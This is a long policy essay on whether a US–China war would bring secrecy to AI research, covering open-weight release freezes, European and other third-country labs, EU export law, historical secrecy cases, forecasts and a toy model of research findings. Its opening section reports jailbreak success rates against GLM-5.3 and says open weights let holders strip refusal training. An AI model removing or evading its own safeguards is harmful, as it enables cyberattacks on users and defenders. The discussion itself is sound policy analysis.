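The main argument for a freeze is that a mistaken freeze can be lifted the next day, but nobody can take back a release. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses all these options once the weights are public, and that anyone holding the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

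GLM-5.3 is a fairly concrete example of the danger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, but other testers have also found the model dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

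A freeze would also give defenders more time to repair vulnerabilities, by lengthening the lag before open models match closed ones. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say that open models with similar abilities arrived five months later.

The best reply is that a freeze by one country gains little of that time. An American freeze would not have affected GLM-5.3, and an enemy state with its own frontier laboratory does not need anyone's open weights to attack. A freeze would mostly hold back criminals and weaker states, along with many defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.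 He argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That seems right about hospitals, but it supports slowing releases more than stopping them.

The main argument for continuing to release open weights is independence. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own language or task, and keep using it without the risk that someone else will switch it off. Customers who depend on a hosted model can lose it suddenly, as happened after the American order of June 2026, when customers around the world lost two Claude models within hours. In a war, every country outside the two camps would have to take that possibility seriously. Open weights also let outsiders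 check a developer's claims about its model, which will be harder to do in other ways if governments start classifying AI research.

Most of these users, however, don't need the newest model. A ministry that translates documents or a hospital that summarizes records could manage for years with the weights it already has. A government could therefore hold back only the few models that add a serious military or hacking ability. This addresses most of the arguments for openness but not the safety researchers' argument, because they most need to examine the models a government would hold back.

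Z.ai has already tried a milder measure than a freeze. It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that selected security partners tested the model during the delay, and that Z.ai then released the weights under a license with almost no restrictions. Two weeks is too short for most organizations to fix anything, but a longer delay could work.

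In the example above, a standard six-month delay would raise the ratio from 3.2 to about 10 and hold it there, whereas under a freeze the ratio would pass 10 after six months and keep growing. The delay would give defenders a year's warning of each new ability and still let researchers and third countries follow with a known lag. It would require Chinese developers to agree, though, which would be very hard for two governments at war to arrange.

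## Whether Europe and other third countries would keep publishing

If the United States and China both stopped releasing models and methods, open research would depend on laboratories in third countries. Many of these laboratories want to publish, and the American order of June 2026 gave their governments a new reason to support them. But nearly all of these laboratories train on American chips, and many are in countries allied to the United States. Laboratories in neutral states and in European countries far from the fighting would probably keep publishing for a while, but they could not keep up with the secret laboratories.

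### The main laboratories

The French company Mistral is the strongest of them. On October 29, 2026, it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that the model came tenth of 23 on a general index from Artificial Analysis. That made it the best Western open-weight model, behind the leading Chinese ones. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, found that a preview had trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

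Large 4 does better in coding, where Mistral calls it effectively tied with GLM-5.3. It also does well in cybersecurity, and it beat every other model on one test of reproducing and patching a software flaw. Maier points out that several closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more skilled.

Mistral is unusually independent because it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centers, without a foreign base model or an American cloud company. But the 3,800 processors came from Nvidia, which is also one of Mistral's earlier investors. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung led the company's €3 billion funding round in September, with a European Commission fund as co-leader.

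The Swiss project Apertus is smaller but more open. Two universities and the national supercomputing center built it, and they publish the training data and code along with the weights. The Swiss AI Initiative claims that Apertus is competitive with top open models of the same size, which is far below the size of Large 4. After a year it had passed four million downloads, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited it, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

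Apertus also depends on American hardware. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a supercomputer built by the American company HPE. The software was also largely Nvidia's, and engineers from both companies are among the paper's co-authors. Thomas Schulthess, the supercomputing center's director, explains why a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026).

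The table gives examples from other countries. Most of these models are now old by the field's standards.

| Country | What its laboratories have released | How capable it was | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere's Command A, March 2025, with weights for noncommercial use | Cohere compared it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 | Nvidia chips, and the American company CoreWeave for a government-backed data center |
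| Japan | A 172-billion-parameter model from the National Institute of Informatics, December 2024, with data and code | Its developers put it above GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022 | Nvidia chips |
| South Korea | Models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, around January 2026, for a government competition | LG's ranked among the ten best open-weight models at the time | Nvidia chips, although Korean companies make much of the memory in them |
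| United Arab Emirates | The Falcon models, trained from scratch, and K2-Think, September 2025 | K2-Think did well at math for its size, but researchers in Zurich disputed its scores | American chips under US export licenses, and Alibaba's Qwen as the base for K2-Think |

Many smaller projects depend on foreign models as well as foreign chips. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analyzes 50 language model projects backed by governments outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they work, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, 17 train one from scratch and four do both. Meta's Llama is the most common base, with 14 of the 36 disclosed uses, followed by Mistral's models with seven. Qwen has five, four of them since the start of 2025. A release freeze would leave projects that adapt American and Chinese models with old weights, unless they switched to Mistral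 or another third-country model.

### Reactions to the June order

When two Claude models became unavailable to customers worldwide in June, foreign governments worried mostly about dependence. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which summarizes a workshop held that month, reports that the main international concern was an American "kill switch" rather than the dangerous abilities the U.S. government had cited.

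Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe three events as quick responses to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana then marketed its Fugu Ultra model as free of export control risk. But developers can't build a model in a day, so the order probably affected the timing and advertising more than the decision to build.

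Longer-term plans are better evidence. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a European Commission package to develop European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and says the June order strengthened the push for national models. By October, Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

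### Why they might keep publishing

A war would make this demand for independence much stronger, and a third-country developer that offered downloadable weights would have few competitors. Governments would also have a reason to pool their work, since few could afford a strong model alone. According to Chavez, 43 of the 50 government-backed projects already release their weights in some form or have promised to.

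Universities would still need to publish, and the open laboratories could recruit people whom secrecy had pushed out of the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories as high as 70%. Even if secrecy agreements kept these people from describing their old work, they could still use their skills, as Bletchley's veterans did.

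But a government can want independence and still keep its research secret. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the bomb research it had helped with during the war. Britain responded by building its own bomb in secret rather than publishing what it knew. In 1958 it got American cooperation back, partly because it had shown that it could build weapons and guard information. Britain could treat AI the same way. RUSI reports that the coalition designing a "fully sovereign" British frontier model includes the defense companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. These companies are unlikely to want the model's weights online in a war.

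### Chips, secrets and American pressure

The United States could discourage a third country from publishing in several ways, the strongest of which is probably restricting its supply of chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, and in 2020 it used the rule to stop Taiwanese factories from making chips for Huawei. It could block sales of new processors, or software support for old ones, to any laboratory that released weights.

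The rule does not give Washington the same control over the models themselves. The Biden administration's abandoned controls would have covered some closed weights trained abroad on advanced chips, but even those controls did not cover open weights. So American officials would probably attach conditions to chip sales instead of claiming that a French model was an American export.

This kind of pressure has worked before. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In 2025 the United States approved large chip sales to G42 and a Saudi company on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Yet K2-Think, which G42 helped develop, was released that year and built on a Chinese base model. The American conditions evidently did not cover every use of a Chinese model, but officials could extend them in a war.

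An ally might also accept secrecy in exchange for access to unreleased American models. Governments that receive American intelligence normally cannot pass it on without permission, and Washington could share models on similar terms. An ally's laboratory that used such a model in its research would have trouble proving that its results contained nothing secret. Stanford FSI suggests that Washington might make separate deals with individual countries to thwart a "third stack," a shared set of chips, models and standards independent of both powers. Each government would have to decide whether to take a good offer now or wait for a coalition that might never form.

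Some governments would stop open publication without any American pressure. Even if they were not fighting China, Europeans would worry that Russia might use newly released weights for hacking. Mistral has already given vetted partners and state authorities a version of Large 4 with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks, without releasing it openly. In a war, a government could ask the company to handle its best models the same way.

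### What European law allows

EU law would not prevent a member state from restricting publication. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a license to export listed technology with both civilian and military uses, and making it available electronically to people outside the EU counts as exporting it. The 2025 update added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to the list, but not the weights of general AI models. The regulation exempts technology already in the public domain and basic scientific research.

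A national government can go further, because Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Article 10 allows other members to require licenses for items on that state's list. The Netherlands used national controls in 2023 to restrict exports of some chipmaking machines after American pressure. France could similarly restrict model weights without waiting for the other 26 members.

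The exemptions may not protect a first publication either. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, that he needed an export license to send the American journal *Science* a paper on how his team had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and got the license, and his institution then challenged the requirement. In 2013 a court sided with the government because the work had a practical aim and the details weren't yet public. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question remains open.

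Most machine learning papers are further from a listed weapon than Fouchier's was, and would have a stronger claim to the exemption for basic research. But many also have a practical aim, so if a country put a training method on its control list, the exemption might not cover the first paper to describe it.

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Courts can still check whether a government has gone too far, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, but judges would probably give a government at war considerable discretion.

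RUSI notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The office can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are meant for safety and compliance with the Act, which does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore stop a dangerous open release, but it would depend on national governments to keep research secret.

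### NATO members, Asian allies and neutral states

A war in the western Pacific would not automatically involve NATO. The alliance's promise of collective defense covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic area, so it would apply to an attack on Alaska or California but not to one on Guam or Hawaii. NATO members agreed in 1960 to protect one another's secret patent applications, but the agreement does not require a country to make its own discoveries secret.

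Members would probably respond differently from one another. Britain and Canada have especially close intelligence ties to the United States and would probably follow its lead on the most sensitive work. France has a stronger tradition of acting alone, and it is home to Mistral, the best open-weight developer outside the two main countries. It might resist American requests for longer, particularly if it were not fighting. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot refused to stop publishing on fission, but he stopped once France itself was at war. If France joined the fighting, Mistral would probably stop releasing its strongest weights, while French universities would probably keep publishing less sensitive papers.

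Japan and South Korea would have far less choice. Both host American forces that China might attack, and both have laws to protect sensitive technology. Japan began keeping some patent applications secret in 2024. Their governments would want AI researchers to work on defense, and might have to divert electricity and chips to it. They would probably restrict frontier research within weeks of an attack. Even if they stayed out of the fighting, they would have to consider that Chinese forces could read anything their researchers published.

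South Korea has some bargaining power because Nvidia needs its memory chips. It could use that power to get access to secret American models, but would have less reason to use it to defend open publication.

Neutral states have the strongest legal basis for continuing to publish. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral country does not have to stop private exports that could help an army, but any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides. Open publication fits this rule well because anyone can download the same paper, and Switzerland could keep releasing its open model Apertus without favoring either side.

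Neutral countries would still need a supply of chips. The Biden administration's abandoned chip export rule would have limited how many advanced chips could be sold to Switzerland, which was not among the 18 close US partners it exempted. Singapore and the Gulf states face the same problem. All these countries might find it easier to keep publishing modest models than to publish anything the US government considered a threat.

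### Whether they could replace the two powers

Europe and other third countries have enough researchers to sustain an open field. About 31% of the NeurIPS 2025 authors in The Economist's sample worked outside China and the United States. If all of them kept publishing, the field would still be large by the standards of ten years ago. But many work in Britain, Canada, Japan or South Korea, and some of the others work in American companies' foreign laboratories. If close American allies also stopped publishing openly, the remaining share would be much smaller.

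Computing power is a tighter limit. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at 5 to 6%, compared with about 75% for the United States. It also reports a severe shortage of advanced AI engineers, with fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy.

The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. Multiplying the two numbers by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating the arithmetic in a training run, gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold of 10^26 in China's draft rules is about sixteen times as high. According to Coles and colleagues, training Apertus took more than 6 million processor-hours. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy all 10,752 of the main chips in Alps for about a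 year, leaving none for Swiss weather forecasters and physicists.

Newer chips would shorten this, but a war around Taiwan could stop their production. Third countries would then have to ration the chips they already owned and compete with the two great powers for replacements as these wore out. Pooling resources would help. Europe already has 19 publicly funded AI centers, and in September 2026 the Swiss project held a meeting for open-model builders to discuss working together. Stanford FSI is probably right that such coalitions are hard to organize, though a long war might make governments more willing to try.

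Third-country laboratories could do much of the research that does not need the largest models, including mathematical theory, small-scale tests of new training methods, and safety research on released models. They could also keep improving cheap models for hospitals and public offices. At the frontier, they could probably only make the lag grow somewhat more slowly than it would with no new releases. Large 4 gives them a much better starting point than they had a year earlier, but Mistral might not be able to buy the chips needed for its successor.

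## Which forms of secrecy a war would probably bring

A war between the United States and China would most likely bring limits on particular research topics and the exclusion of enemy nationals. Classification of the whole field is the least likely outcome. This ranking is based mainly on how long earlier attempts at secrecy lasted, and why.

| Case | Who started it | What it covered | Who paid for the work | Whether a rival already knew | How long it held | How it leaked or ended |
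|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Physicists, then the Army | Papers, then a whole industry | Universities at first, then the state | The basic physics, but not how to build a bomb | About five years for most of the physics | Spies informed Moscow; the Smyth Report released part of it |
| MIT radar | The British and US governments | Microwave equipment | The state | Germany had its own radar | Five years | The government let the laboratory publish |
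| Colossus | The British government | Ten machines and their method | The state | Americans soon built comparable electronics | About thirty years | Veterans and historians wrote about it, and officials gave way |
| Break of 1914 | The war, then Allied scientists | Journals, meetings and contacts | Universities and governments | Each camp had strong science of its own | Until 1926 | The research council dropped its boycott |
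| Patent secrecy orders | Congress and the Patent Office | 11,182 applications | Companies, inventors and the state | Mostly unknown | Up to five years | Mass cancellation in 1945 |
| Cryptography, 1970s to 1990s | The NSA, GCHQ and IBM | Papers, patents and software | The state, IBM and universities | Outsiders caught up | Up to sixteen years for one technique | Rediscovery, lawsuits and foreign products |
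| Order against two Claude models | The Commerce Department | Foreigners' use of the models | Anthropic | In dispute | Under three weeks | The government lifted it |
| Codebreaking pause | The NSA | One line of AI research | The companies | Unknown | Months before the public heard | Press reports, though the pause may continue |
| China's draft controls | Two ministries | Transfers of top models and some tools | Mostly companies | American laboratories had stronger models | Only a registration duty is in force | Final rules are pending |
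| NeurIPS handbook | The organizers, by mistake | Papers from listed institutions | The authors' employers | The papers were the rival's own | Four days | A boycott and an apology |

No such table can include secrets that still hold, so it probably makes secrecy look weaker than it is.

### What favored secrecy

The longest-lasting secrets were narrow, and few institutions held them. Colossus was a machine for attacking one cipher, and differential cryptanalysis was a single technique known inside IBM and the NSA. An official could easily tell whether a document revealed either one. The NSA was much less successful when it tried to control cryptography as an academic subject.

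State funding made secrecy easier, because a government can write it into a contract, but secrecy sometimes worked without state funding. Gregory Breit's panel held back university papers on fission, though no law required this, and IBM kept quiet about one of its own discoveries. In both cases only a few people had to agree.

A government also needs to believe that it has something to protect. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* says that a country may classify information because it gives the country a significant advantage or because it would give an adversary a damaging one. The second reason fits the physicists of 1940, who feared that Germany might be ahead of them. A government can still keep details secret from a rival that has general knowledge of a technology, as the Allies did when they hid their best radar components from a country that already had radar. But secrecy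 is harder to justify when the rival may have the same thing, as Anthropic argued about the abilities of its two Claude models.

### How machine learning compares

A file of weights or an attack on a particular cipher is much easier to protect than AI research. The file has an owner and a location, and officials can describe the attack in a sentence. Machine learning as a whole is far too broad to be a recognizable secret, and a cheaper way to train a model is as useful to a bank as to an army.

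Whether the field has few enough institutions depends on the stage of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce an international ban on some AI research, which raises a similar problem. About half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and only laboratories with a lot of computing capacity can find out which ones still work.

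Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the frontier. That is well below the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, so a secret project could absorb them. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, which might let a laboratory share its most important methods with fewer people. Scher warns that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, so automation could also help anyone working outside the rules.

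AI differs most from the wartime projects in its funding. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop, sorted 35 past American innovations by who led them. The government led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI advances. Defense contracts could change this in a war, though companies would start with their own chips, customers and foreign investors.

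American officials believe the United States has a lead, at least in closed models. Because that lead is a matter of months, they would have a strong reason to protect new methods immediately and a weaker one to keep them secret for decades.

### Five measures, from most to least likely

Limits on selected topics come first because the United States already seems to have one in peacetime. A discovery with direct military use, such as a way to break a cipher, would probably lead to more limits. Officials would start with private requests to a few companies and add contracts and clearances later. VandeHei reports that the NSA's talks with the companies stayed secret for months, and that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the top models. The NSA would therefore probably have a large part in any wartime limits.

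Choosing and naming the forbidden topics would be difficult. During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship screened periodicals for sensitive information, which from 1943 included "atom smashing" and "atomic fission." According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, compliance was entirely voluntary. Anyone who sees such a list can learn what the government is worried about. General-purpose models add another problem, because someone with a strong enough model can work on a forbidden topic without specialist training.

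A government is nearly as likely to exclude enemy nationals, and would probably do so sooner, since the outbreak of fighting would be enough reason. Visa bans and sanctions would keep most of them out of conferences. Laboratories would find it harder to exclude people they depend on. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from two models, then exempted them two weeks later. A wartime government might also start with a sweeping ban and then exempt people the companies could not replace, though it would probably be less willing to exempt Chinese citizens.

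A freeze on releasing the most capable open weights ranks third. It might follow a serious attack carried out with an open model, or the development of a model whose abilities the armed forces wanted for themselves. Washington could ask a handful of American developers to hold back models above some threshold, and Beijing could stop granting the automatic licenses in its draft rules. Both governments would have to act before a model was released. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

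The American government would hesitate to freeze open-weight releases on its own, because users abroad would turn to Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly for this reason. Peacetime policy has also avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over alleged distillation. Zhou describes a response based on procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors. If China froze its releases first, however, the United States would lose its best reason not to freeze its own.

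Prepublication review would probably begin after a scare, such as the discovery that an enemy had used a newly published method. There is a precedent from the Second World War, when TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. So much new physics was secret that the *Physical Review* went from two issues a month to one.

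Researchers now publish far more papers, and they can post a preprint before any official knows about it. AI could do the first sorting. Scher suggests software that would screen a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, and show human inspectors only the possible violations. Such software might still miss an idea whose importance nobody had recognized. Review would probably cover frontier companies and university groups with defense funding, and let most other academics decide for themselves what to publish.

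Classifying the whole field is the least likely measure. Congress would probably consider it only if most members believed that AI methods themselves could decide the war. It would likely model the statute on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Quist noted in 2002 that this act and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes ever to set up a program to restrict information.

Enforcement might be easier than the small experiments suggest. Scher guesses that criminal penalties under an international ban would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. But Congress would still have to distinguish military methods from commercial ones and write a law that courts would uphold under the First Amendment. The Chinese government could ignore the courts, but it would find the two kinds of methods just as hard to distinguish.

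### A short war and a long one

The table compares a limited war that ends within a few months with one that lasts more than a year and mobilizes both economies. The likelihoods are rough judgments based on the cases above.

| Measure | Short, limited war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selected topics | Almost certain | Almost certain, with more topics |
| Exclusion of enemy nationals | Very likely at conferences, partial in laboratories | Almost certain at conferences, with some exceptions in laboratories |
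| Freeze on the most capable open weights | About even odds that at least one side imposes it | Likely on both sides |
| Prepublication review | Unlikely beyond defense-funded work | Likely for frontier companies and defense-funded groups |
| Classification of the whole field | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

In a short war, officials would have time only for measures they can take under existing powers. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) points out that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build. In a longer war, governments could build them, pass new laws and bring more of the research under contract.

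Restrictions might also come after the fighting. The Atomic Energy Act became law almost a year after Japan surrendered, and Allied scientists began their formal boycott of Germany only as the First World War ended. A short war that left both countries expecting another could therefore lead to more secrecy in the years after it than during it.

### What forecasters have said

No published forecast appears to estimate the chance of classification, nationalization or an open-weight ban in a war. The closest evidence is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 53% of respondents expected a US–China conflict to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. More than 60% expected nationalizing a frontier laboratory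 to do the same.

Brandt and Segal suggest that a conflict might make both governments guard their advances more tightly, but this is their interpretation of the answers to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*. The questionnaire used the phrase "military conflict or acute crisis", so some respondents may have imagined a standoff without fighting. Most respondents were based in North America, and only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI.

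Other forecasts cover government control without specifying a war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed two days before the June order against Anthropic. That order did not count as a restriction on a first release because the models it covered were already public.

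The workshop on the US government's role asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to predict who would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming it appeared in the United States by 2035. On average they gave a government-led project a 34% chance, with uncertainty ranging from 11% to 61%. They put a consortium of laboratories at 14%, nationalization of a company partway through at 4%, and legal compulsion at 3%. They expected the government to prefer less coercive arrangements that kept private talent available. They also saw China's military threat as a major reason for a government project, so a war would presumably make one more likely.

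Forecasts for broader questions are higher. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) showed a 20% chance that the government would take over an AI company or project before 2029. A prediction market tracked by Octagon AI showed a 40% chance of a takeover before 2030. A takeover would make secrecy easier to impose, but neither forecast covers classification.

### Whether commercial secrecy leaves little to change

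The leading companies already hide so much of their research that a war might seem to change little besides the paperwork. At least some of them reportedly paused codebreaking research at the NSA's request. On this view, the government could get most of the secrecy it wanted without a new law, and readers of machine learning papers would notice little difference.

This is largely right about training methods at the frontier, but companies mostly protect those methods against competitors, and an enemy intelligence service is a much stronger opponent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security. Even Los Alamos failed to stop espionage, and officials did not realize it at the time. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists,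 quotes the Manhattan Project's internal history from 1944, which claimed that investigators had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information."

Commercial secrecy also leaves much of the field open. It does not stop Moonshot from releasing weights or a university from hiring Chinese students. In a war, an academic group that studies the latest Qwen model with colleagues in Beijing could lose both the colleagues and access to new models, while an engineer at a frontier company might mainly notice the guards and background checks.

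## Whether secrecy would slow or speed AI progress

Secrecy would make researchers repeat more of each other's work, but a state-backed project could pool the staff, chips and secrets of companies that now compete. The leading project would probably lose little speed, and might gain some for a year or two, while most people outside it fell behind.

### A model with 100 findings

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these effects trade off. Suppose researchers could make 100 useful findings in a year, and each research group has a 20% chance of making each one, independently of the other groups. One group misses a given finding with probability 0.8, so *n* groups all miss it with probability 0.8^*n*. Anyone who sees the work of *n* groups therefore has, on average, 100 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) findings.

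The field in this example has five companies that publish nothing and five open groups, such as universities, that publish everything. In peacetime, each company knows its own findings and those of the five open groups, so *n* is 6 and the company has 74.

| What happens | Findings the best-informed laboratory has | Findings each open group has |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compete, open groups publish | 74 | 67 |
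| Companies merge in secret, open groups publish | 89 | 67 |
| Companies merge in secret, open groups stop publishing | 67 | 20 |
| Nobody merges and nobody publishes | 20 | 20 |

If a government merged the companies into one project but let the universities keep publishing, that project would have the most findings. If the open groups also stopped publishing, the project would have seven fewer findings than each company had in peacetime, while each open group would have 47 fewer.

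The project could recover the seven findings it lost if its five teams put in 20% more search effort. That would be equivalent to adding a sixth team and would raise the total from 67 back to 74. Each team's chance of making a given finding would only have to rise from 20% to about 23.5%. A wartime government could probably manage that by moving engineers from consumer products to research.

A government might still silence the open groups if it cares more about its lead than its speed. Suppose the enemy has a merged project of the same size, and both projects can read whatever the open groups publish. Each project then has about seven findings that the other lacks. If the open groups stop publishing, that number rises to 22, although each project has fewer findings in total.

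### When a few findings matter most

Real findings vary greatly in importance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which changes had reduced the computing power needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with one component altered at a time, compared designs at several sizes, and extrapolated to larger ones. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text.

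If only two of the 100 findings mattered, the averages in the model would stay the same, but luck would matter much more. A company that reads five open groups would have both findings 54% of the time. The merged project, with no open groups to read, would have both 45% of the time and neither about 11% of the time.

However, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind discovered and published the two changes, and a national project would presumably include such laboratories. Large laboratories also gain more from this kind of discovery. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much for a harder one. The largest models they tested had only about 29 million parameters, so the exact gains at the frontier are uncertain.

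### Pooled computing power

A project also needs chips to test its ideas and train its models. In the data behind *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the computing power used to train the best model rose almost 5,000-fold between late 2022 and early 2025, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

Merging the companies would pool their chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that this alone would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power and put the growth of training runs about a year ahead of the trend. If annual spending also matched the Apollo program's peak share of the economy, the project could be about two years ahead.

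The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods took about 20 months. At that rate, a one-time gain of four or five times in computing power is worth roughly 14 to 16 months of shared progress. A merged project that received no outside ideas could therefore stay level for a little over a year, and probably longer, because it would discover many of those ideas itself.

But Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could prevent Nvidia from supplying the chips. They also point out that a much larger training run needs preliminary experiments, some of which have to be done in order. Pooling existing chips would still help if new ones stopped arriving, but the armed forces would want to use some of the pooled chips for running models rather than training them.

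### Losses that build up

The model treats each year separately, although new findings often depend on old ones. In an extreme case of this dependence, a laboratory can make one of next year's findings only if it already has a matching one from this year. After three years, the merged project without outside ideas makes 30 findings a year and a company that reads the open groups makes 40, so the gap between them has grown from 9% to 24%. Real laboratories would recover some of what they missed, but a long war would probably set a closed project back more than a short war would.

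Compartmentalization, which Szilard blamed for delaying the atomic bomb, would do more immediate damage. If each of the five teams received only half of every other team's findings, it would know 48 findings instead of 67. Most of the benefit of merging comes from internal sharing, so a project that imposed strict secrecy between its own teams would lose much of that benefit.

### How fast secret methods spread

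DeepSeek quickly replicated OpenAI's reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

A competitor that learns how a model works cannot immediately build one as good. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Distillation may reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage.

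Secrecy can also block only some of the ways a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower's progress as the sum of its own research and diffusion from the leader, with diffusion closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Perfect secrecy would reduce diffusion to zero, but the follower's own research would continue. Toner (2026) stressed to a US Senate committee that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that Chinese companies may also get American secrets through hacking and insiders.

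Better protection for methods would also slow down the project's own researchers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the think tank RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes security measures that would restrict remote work, travel and communication. Some might require government support and years of preparation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise organizations to weigh the value of each insight against the burden of protecting it.

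People disagree about how many important technical secrets AI companies have. The forum post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that they have few, because open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. That is reasonable evidence, but the small gap could also mean that companies have valuable secrets and protect them poorly. Better security would accomplish a lot if so, but little if there are few secrets to protect.

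### Incentives to hurry

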